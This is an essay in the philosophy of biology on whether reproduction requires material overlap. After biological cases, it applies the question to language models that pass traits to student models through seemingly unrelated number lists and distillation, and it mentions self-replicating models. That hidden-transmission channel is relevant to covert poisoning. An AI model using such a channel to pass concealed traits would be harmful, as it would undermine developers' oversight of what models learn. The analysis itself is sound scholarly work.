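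Prions, which cause mad cow disease, are a weaker example. A prion is an abnormally folded protein that can make a normal protein with the same amino acid sequence change shape and become a prion too. But the normal protein already had all its material and its sequence, and the prion changed only its fold. Godfrey-Smith calls this "very dubious as a case of reproduction", because it looks more like the transformation of an existing thing than the creation of a new one.

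He also describes LINE transposons, stretches of DNA that can insert new copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome. The cell transcribes the transposon into RNA and makes proteins from it. These proteins attach to the RNA, carry it back into the nucleus, cut a chromosome and copy the sequence into the gap as DNA. The original stays where it was and contributes no material to the new copy. When the cell divides, however, the same transposon replicates with the rest of the genome, and each daughter molecule gets half of its material.

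Transposons are a useful test because they reproduce both with and without material overlap. A mutation in a transposon's sequence could pass to descendants either way, so its inheritance doesn't depend on whether the parent's material is passed on too.

Godfrey-Smith concludes from these cases that the logic of Darwinism does not require parents to contribute matter. Griesemer can agree about evolution in general, since he allows for evolution without reproducers. But if the retrovirus does not reproduce in his sense, its evolution counts as non-biological on his account, like that of ideas, which few biologists would accept.

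### Reproduction with outside machinery

Godfrey-Smith also classifies reproducers by where the machinery for reproduction comes from. A simple reproducer, such as a bacterium, uses its own. A collective reproducer has parts that can themselves reproduce largely with their own resources. A scaffolded reproducer depends on the machinery of something else. Burian notes in a review of the book that this scheme counts genes, but not cells, as scaffolded reproducers.

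Whether reproduction is scaffolded is a separate matter from whether it is formal:

| Example | Machinery | Matter from the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | its own | yes |
| Lichen that breaks into fragments | that of its fungus and algae | yes |
| Chromosome in a dividing cell | the cell's | yes |
| Retrovirus | the host cell's | essentially none |

A chromosome cannot copy itself without the cell around it, but each daughter chromosome still contains half of the original DNA. Dependence on outside machinery is therefore not evidence against material overlap between parent and offspring.

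All of Godfrey-Smith's formal reproducers need cells, however, and cells reproduce with overlap. He accepts that formal reproducers depend on entities that reproduce differently. A weaker condition may therefore still hold, in which overlap is necessary somewhere in a living system but not for every reproducer in it. His examples are consistent with this condition but don't establish it, because other kinds of life may be possible.

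### Griesemer's later replies

Griesemer's position on material overlap has shifted. In 2005 he called it "a necessary condition for a system to count as biological" (quoted in Babcock 2019, *Are synthetic genomes parts of a genetic lineage?*). By 2014, in response to Godfrey-Smith, he described it as a heuristic. He still thought it "basic to all cases of reproduction", but proposed that where there seems to be little overlap, biologists should look elsewhere for the material relations that explain development.

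He applied this to HIV. As Halfmann explains in a review of *Developing Scaffolds in Evolution, Culture, and Cognition*, Griesemer treated the host cell as a scaffold for the virus's development and paid particular attention to hybrids of RNA and DNA. The biology of infection shows how the argument can work:

| Stage | Material kept from the stage before |
|---|---|
| Viral RNA enters the cell | – |
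| A DNA strand forms on the RNA | the viral RNA |
| A second DNA strand replaces the RNA | the first DNA strand |
| The double-stranded DNA joins a chromosome | both DNA strands |
| The cell transcribes new viral RNA | none, once the RNA has left the DNA |

Neighbouring stages share material until the last step, even though none of the original RNA remains once the DNA has two strands. Similarly, in cell division, each cell shares material with its parent but rarely contains any from a distant ancestor.

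The last step is harder to fit to the definition. While the new RNA is forming, it is paired with viral DNA in a short-lived hybrid. If that hybrid counts as the parent, the new virus contains part of its parent, but the parent is then no longer the virus particle that infected the cell. This reply keeps the condition by changing what counts as parent and offspring, and that change needs some justification other than the wish to find overlap. The hybrid's role in the virus's development could provide one.

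Babcock finds another reply in Griesemer's 2014 work, based on who owns the material. An observer can trace the matter in a new virus to its source, the host cell, or to its assembler, the infecting virus. Just as an organism's body belongs to the organism and not to the food it once ate, the virus might take ownership of the cell's material before passing it on.

The comparison with food is only partly convincing. An animal absorbs food into its body before any of that matter reaches its offspring, whereas the infecting particle never contained the material of the new virus. Controlling how material is assembled is a weaker relation than having it as a part. If control were enough, the paper in a photocopier might count as part of the original document, and overlap would no longer distinguish reproduction from copying. Only the requirement that offspring develop would still exclude the photocopy.

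### A synthetic yeast chromosome

Babcock tests the ownership argument on the synthetic chromosomes of the Sc2.0 project, which aims to build the whole genome of baker's yeast. The project's researchers join pieces of DNA 60 to 70 bases long into blocks of 750 base pairs, then replace sections of the natural chromosome with larger assemblies. Manufacturers often supply the nucleotides, so the new DNA need not contain material from any yeast cell.

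In Babcock's account, the researchers and their machines take ownership of the nucleotides and pass them to the chromosome, so the process counts as reproduction with material overlap. But the chromosome's lineage follows the information in its sequence, so the chromosome belongs to the yeast lineage, not the laboratory's.

A parent usually supplies both material and sequence, but here people and machines supplied the material and the yeast supplied only the sequence. The chromosome resembles the yeast, not the people or machines. The yeast is the relevant parent for heredity, because differences between natural sequences would lead to corresponding differences between the synthetic ones. The example therefore supports heredity without material overlap more clearly than it supports an extended idea of overlap.

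Babcock reports that the philosopher Monika Piotrowska draws a different conclusion about such cases. She argues that a mammoth genome built entirely from scratch would lack the material connection that species membership requires, so an animal with that genome might look exactly like a mammoth without being one. Her claim is about species and descent, and does not depend on how many mammoth traits the animal has.

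Babcock also raises a difficulty for accounts based on information alone. If researchers copied 99% of a genome and generated the rest at random, the result would presumably still descend from the original. It is less clear whether it would if they copied only 1%. Any precise threshold would be arbitrary, but Godfrey-Smith does not need one. He expects clear cases of reproduction to shade into growth and transformation, and heritability also comes in degrees.

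### Selection without parents

The usual argument for requiring heredity is that selection could not accumulate useful changes if parents did not pass on their favourable traits. In *Heredity without parents and offspring*, Charbonneau examines this argument's assumption that heredity must be a similarity between particular parents and their offspring.

In *Populations without Reproduction*, Charbonneau (2014) divides reproduction into multiplication, which produces new individuals, and inheritance, which makes them resemble their parents. At the level of the population, multiplication provides what he calls generation, and inheritance provides what he calls memory. He argues that a population needs both to evolve by natural selection, but that other processes can supply them without parent-offspring lineages.

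Suppose, for example, that a population's members average 10 in size and that the smallest break up, leaving survivors that average 12. A process shared by the whole population then forms new members, whose sizes vary around the survivors' average. No new member has a parent of its own, so there is no parent-offspring slope to measure. But the population keeps the effect of the first round of selection, and the next round can push the average above 12.

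This population evolves without heredity, if heredity means resemblance to one's own parents. It may not be able to evolve anything complex, though, because a shared average loses the particular combinations of traits that made some survivors successful. Bourrat (2014) similarly describes models in which selection works without reproduction or heredity, but holds that both matter for complex adaptation.

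If Charbonneau is right that natural selection does not need reproduction, then the theory of natural selection gives no reason to require material overlap. His argument is still compatible with Griesemer's definition of reproduction, because overlap could be essential to reproduction even if some populations evolve without reproducing.

### Overlap and accurate transmission

The claim about fidelity is the easiest to defend. Griesemer calls material overlap "one way" to pass on developmental capacities reliably, which allows for others. When a parent packs more of what its offspring need into an egg or a cell, their development depends less on finding the right conditions outside. This also has drawbacks. More yolk in an egg, for example, protects the embryo against a food shortage but may slow the division of its cells.

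A photocopier lacks the advantage of material overlap. Since no part of the original becomes part of the copy, the machine must store the whole pattern temporarily and rebuild it on new paper. It is far more complex than either sheet, and it depends on repair workers and deliveries of supplies. A cell can work in simpler surroundings partly because it inherits its copying machinery along with its DNA.

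Cells copy DNA very accurately. Godfrey-Smith estimates from published mutation rates that a human cell division introduces about 1.8 single-base changes in a genome of six billion bases. Material overlap contributes directly to this accuracy. After replication, repair enzymes can find mismatched bases and correct the new strand against the old one. They can do this only because the daughter molecule still contains a strand from its parent.

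Retroviruses copy their genes much less accurately, but this may be because the enzyme that turns their RNA into DNA cannot proofread, rather than because there is no overlap. The synthetic yeast chromosomes are better evidence that transmission without overlap can be accurate. Babcock reports no detectable difference in fitness between yeast with a synthetic third chromosome and the natural strain. Making that chromosome took a laboratory, commercial suppliers and a living yeast cell to hold it, which fits Griesemer's point that copying without overlap needs complex surroundings.

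Which material a parent passes on also matters. Pinot meunier, one of the champagne grapes that Godfrey-Smith discusses, differs from Pinot noir because of a mutation in the outermost of the three cell layers at its growing tips. Growers propagate the vine from cuttings, which preserve the mutation because they contain all three layers. A seed also contains material from its parent, but pollen and ovules come from the second layer, so a vine grown from seed would not inherit the mutation.

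## What the transfer experiments imply for material overlap

A model's weights are numbers, so even ordinary fine-tuning passes no material from parent to offspring. A computer reads the numbers from a file and writes them into the memory of other machines, and the file stays where it was. Literal material overlap is therefore absent from every method of making one language model from another, and no result about hidden transmission could count for or against it. Griesemer's distinction between copying and reproduction already covers such cases. A diagram by Wimsatt and Griesemer, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), puts the two on separate branches of multiplication. Under this distinction, a fine-tuned model would count as a copy, however closely it resembled the original.

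The experiments become relevant only if weights have some equivalent of overlap.

### Parameters in place of parts

For language models, the nearest equivalent of material overlap is parameters carried over from parent to offspring. A new model would then overlap with an earlier one if its starting weights are copies of the earlier model's weights, though this is an inference and not an established definition. It refers to starting weights because full fine-tuning can change every weight, much as a cell can replace most of the matter it began with. Two models can share an initialization without any overlap, because two computers that run the same program with the same random seed can generate the same initial weights without copying anything from each other.

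Some features of material overlap do not apply to language models. Matter can be in only one place at a time, so a biologist can find a parent by tracing it. Developers can copy a weight file into a million new models without changing the original, and the weights alone do not show which file they came from.

Material overlap and resemblance are also independent in biology, for example in ferns. But a model that starts with all of its parent's parameters behaves like the parent until further training changes it, so it would be unsurprising if carrying over parameters helped heredity.

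Unlike an egg, which contains working machinery, weights do nothing without software and processors. People supply these, so every language model would be a scaffolded reproducer in Godfrey-Smith's sense. But part of Griesemer's reason for requiring overlap still applies, because base weights hold abilities that took a whole pretraining run to build, and a student that starts from them can learn a preference from 10,000 short lists.

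Several authors who apply Darwinian concepts to AI do not require even this weaker kind of overlap. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions partly because they can learn from other AIs. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, counts distillation as a form of reproduction, alongside fine-tuning and training the next generation of models. On this account, heredity requires only that descendants inherit "substantial structure" from their parents, and inheriting a dataset or a training recipe can be enough. Dalla Riva treats the steps within one training run as development, so only whole trained models reproduce.

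These definitions show that Darwinian theory can easily do without material overlap. They are weak evidence against requiring overlap, because they omit the requirement without any argument against it. Dalla Riva also presents the theory as conditional and considers its assumptions more plausible for small laboratory populations than for commercial models.

### Where the student's weights come from

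Let $\theta_0$ again be the base weights and $d$ a fine-tuned teacher's change from them. A new model could acquire the trait in any of these ways:

| New model | Starting weights | Source of the weights | Route of the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copy of the teacher | $\theta_0 + d$ | the teacher | weights |
| Student with the teacher's base weights | $\theta_0$ | the base model | data |
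| Student with a different initialization | unrelated to $\theta_0$ | another pretraining run | data |

Only the fine-tuned copy gets parameters from the teacher. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, made such copies for six generations. He started each model from its parent's LoRA adapter, trained the adapter further on one new skill and passed the result to the next generation, a process he compares to Lamarck's inheritance of acquired characters. In lineages that never merged with others, accuracy on the learned skills stayed near 0.78, and accuracy on the first skill rose from 0.85 to 0.88. But each training set also contained 150 examples of earlier skills, so the copied weights may not fully explain these results.

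A student in the standard experiment starts from $\theta_0$ and never receives $d$. If the teacher's preference comes from a system prompt, there is no $d$. The teacher's weights are then the base weights, so the student starts with all of its teacher's parameters, but so does the control student, whose teacher has no preference. Since $\theta_0$ is the same for all of them, it cannot explain why one student prefers owls and another does not. A constant has zero covariance with any variable, so the whole parent-offspring slope must come from differences in the training data.

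The base weights do affect how steep that slope is. But the teacher and student both got these weights from the same base model, as siblings share genes that neither got from the other. The student therefore seems to need the weights less as material from a parent than as a shared mechanism, which the teacher uses to encode a signal and the student uses to decode it. This is an inference from the design of the experiment.

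The argument needs a qualification when a population includes several base models. Suppose that Qwen models name dolphins more often than Llama models do, and that every student has the same base weights as its teacher. Students would then resemble their teachers to some extent even if the training data had no effect. This resemblance would come from the base model rather than the teacher, but using the slope across the whole population to measure heredity would include it. Comparing students with matched controls removes the effect.

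### Evidence for shared machinery

If shared weights acted like parental material, a teacher with the student's base weights should usually pass on the most, and swapping teacher and student should make little difference. Tang and colleagues found that swapping them made a large difference, and that with soft labels, a teacher built on a different model was often better. In five such pairs, the better teacher also had the weaker preference, so a stronger preference cannot explain its advantage.

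Soft labels can reveal the trait directly, so a student needs little help to learn it from them. The same-model advantage returned with number lists, where the link to the trait is obscure. This pattern is expected if shared weights mainly help the student detect the trait in the data.

Identical weights do little for transfer before that machinery has developed. When Tang and colleagues used soft labels with copies of one Pythia checkpoint from step 1,000 as teacher and student, almost nothing passed between them. Models became able to pass on the preference only between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and to acquire it only later. The teachers were still becoming able to learn the preference themselves at this stage, which may explain part of the early failure.

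The digit-network results support the same conclusion, since a student with new hidden layers could still learn if its output heads matched the teacher's. Long and Paulo's experiment without a teacher also supports it, because it suggests that part of what looks like inheritance comes from the student's own response to numbers.

Model merging offers a rough parallel. Gilestro merged 39 pairs of specialist models, all made from one frozen base model. Merging did the most damage when the two parents had learned contradictory conventions for their answers. The damage tracked how often the parents disagreed on the same questions, while measures of their weights predicted little of it, although the sample was too small to rank the individual measures reliably. Sharing a base model was therefore not enough to make the parents compatible.

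### A retrovirus and its host

A trait that passes only to students with suitable base weights need not pass through those weights. A retrovirus also depends on machinery it did not make. Its genes have an effect only in a cell that can transcribe and translate them, and HIV can enter only cells with certain surface proteins. The virus needs the host cell for transmission, but that does not make the cell part of the parent virus.

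In this comparison, the number lists correspond to the viral genes and the student's base weights to the host cell. Two strains of a virus differ because of their sequences, while the host supplies what both need. Likewise, students with the same base weights differ because of their teachers' lists.

The comparison fails in other respects. Retroviruses carry their own enzyme for turning RNA into DNA, as Godfrey-Smith notes, whereas a list of numbers contains no such machinery. An infected cell also makes new virus particles, but the teacher's lists only change an existing model, which is closer to what a prion does to a normal protein.

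If a virus can take ownership of the cell's material before passing it on, as Griesemer replies, a teacher might also take ownership of the student's weights as its data reshape them. The student would then overlap materially with its teacher whatever weights it started from. That would save the overlap condition, but finding that transmission requires shared base weights would no longer be evidence for the condition. Babcock avoids this problem by holding that information can maintain a lineage, which then does not depend on who owns the material.

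### Heredity, reproduction and fidelity

In experiments with fine-tuned teachers, traits have passed to students that received no parameters from their teachers. Heredity between models therefore does not require material overlap, if overlap means that the student receives parameters from its teacher.

The transfer through number lists between Pythia and OLMo also counts against the weaker condition that parent and offspring must at least have weights from a common source. Ordinary distillation would be a counterexample too, but hidden transmission is especially interesting because the early experiments seemed to show that heredity through data still depended on shared weights.

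These experiments cannot establish whether reproduction requires material overlap. They show which traits pass from one model to another, but whether the second model counts as offspring depends on the definition of reproduction. A definition that requires parameters from the parent would include fine-tuned copies and exclude student models. One that requires matter from the parent would exclude both, and Dalla Riva's definition includes both. The choice between these definitions has to depend on what the concept of reproduction is for.

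The evidence best supports the claim that material overlap makes transmission more accurate. A fine-tuned copy of the teacher starts with the teacher's trait, and students that share the teacher's base weights usually learn more from its number lists than other students do. However, only the fine-tuned copy gains this accuracy from the teacher's own parameters.

The training method can matter as much as the weights. Feng and colleagues found that transmission depends not only on LoRA rank but also on whether training penalises large LoRA weights. Rank-256 students barely acquired the cat preference from 10,000 lists without a penalty, but with one they acquired it about as strongly as unpenalised rank-8 students. A pair of models therefore has no single slope, much as heritability in biology depends on the environment as well as on the organisms.

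### Weak transfer and the response to selection

A defender of overlap can point out that transfer is usually weak without shared base weights. We can judge how much this matters with the breeder's equation, which multiplies the slope by the strength of selection. The figures below are invented for illustration.

Suppose half of the teachers always show a trait and the other half never do. If we score these teachers 1 and 0, the slope is the difference between the two groups of students, which is also the measure of transfer. An experimenter then selects teachers so that their mean rises by 0.20, from 0.50 to 0.70.

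| | Shared base weights | No shared base weights |
|---|---|---|
| Students of trait-bearing teachers | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Students of neutral teachers | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Slope | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| Students' mean without selection | 0.365 | 0.015 |
| Students' mean with selection | 0.499 | 0.021 |
| Response to selection | 0.134 | 0.006 |

The response to selection is 0.67 × 0.20 = 0.134 when teacher and student share base weights and 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.006 when they don't. It has to be measured against the students of unselected teachers, because the students' mean is lower than the teachers' even without selection.

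Both slopes are positive, so both populations have heredity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example with a slope of 0.2. Parents of size 0.75 have three offspring with an average size of 0.85, and parents of size 1 have four with an average of 0.90. If the two types of parent are equally common, the population's average size rises from 0.875 to about 0.879, so natural selection still works when copying is poor, but more slowly.

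The weakness becomes more serious over several generations. Suppose students become teachers in turn and the slope also holds for teachers with intermediate preferences, a further assumption. Without more selection, the gain of 0.134 would shrink to 0.090 in the next generation and 0.060 in the one after. The gain of 0.006 would shrink to 0.00018 in one generation. Selection could hardly build on earlier gains that disappear that quickly.

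The response of 0.006 could also be due to chance. If students' scores had a standard deviation of 0.05, the average of 100 students would have a standard error of 0.005, almost as large as the response. Heredity may still be possible without shared weights, but transfer this weak is a good reason to doubt that such heredity could support much cumulative evolution.

### Single traits

An organism inherits thousands of traits together, while the controlled evidence for transfer through numbers between different models covers only preferences for animals, trees and colours. This difference is a reason not to treat a student's new preference as evidence that the student is its teacher's offspring, since nearly everything else about the student comes from its base weights. The transfer could still count as heredity, because biologists can calculate a slope for one trait at a time.

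Data can carry many traits at once if it shows them openly. In Gilestro's simplest model, a parent's knowledge is a set of 1,000 items with different frequencies, and the child learns from a random sample of 200. An item with a frequency of 2% would be missing from about 2% of such samples, and one with a frequency of 0.1% would be missing from about 82%, so common traits pass on fairly reliably while rare ones tend to disappear. The number-list experiments provide no comparable evidence that unrelated models can pass on many traits together.

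Measuring one trait at a time can also understate heredity because of cross-trait transfer. If a teacher that prefers vermilion produces a student that prefers red, the slope for vermilion will be low even though the student has become more like its teacher.

### Influence and reproduction

A teacher might also influence its student without being its parent. Godfrey-Smith's starting definition of reproduction, in which a new individual comes into existence mainly because of particular earlier individuals of the same kind, supports this objection. The student in the standard experiment gets most of its abilities from the base model and one preference from the teacher.

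In typical Darwinian evolution, individuals inherit their traits from a few parents. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, consider the evolution of AI less typically Darwinian because developers borrow improvements from many lineages and often introduce large changes by design. Bacteria can exchange genes directly, and Babcock notes that the ancestry of a bacterial cell can therefore differ from the ancestry of its genes. Similarly, a student's base weights and its preference for owls would have separate histories.

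The objection is largely right about the standard experiment. The slope in the illustration would then measure transmission between relatives, which is heritability only in a loose sense. But a defender of overlap who accepts the objection can no longer use the experiment as evidence, because if the teacher is not a parent, the student's need for the same base weights cannot show what offspring need from their parents.

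The objection is much weaker for a model that learns nearly everything from an earlier one. Gilestro trained an image-generating network on handwritten digits, then trained a fresh copy only on digits the first had generated. After fifteen generations, the thirty kinds of digit had collapsed into one. When Gilestro added 10% real digits in each generation, all thirty kinds survived. Without the real digits, each later network learned what it could generate from its predecessor's output, which comes close to Godfrey-Smith's formal reproduction, although the copying was poor.

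Copying through information can also be very accurate. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes language models that pass on a text genome with heritable variation. The simplest ancestor copied itself so well that the researchers had to build a deliberately poor replicator to test whether selection could improve it. The digits and the genomes openly contain what the next model needs, so neither is a case of hidden transmission, but both are better candidates than the owl experiment for reproduction through information alone.
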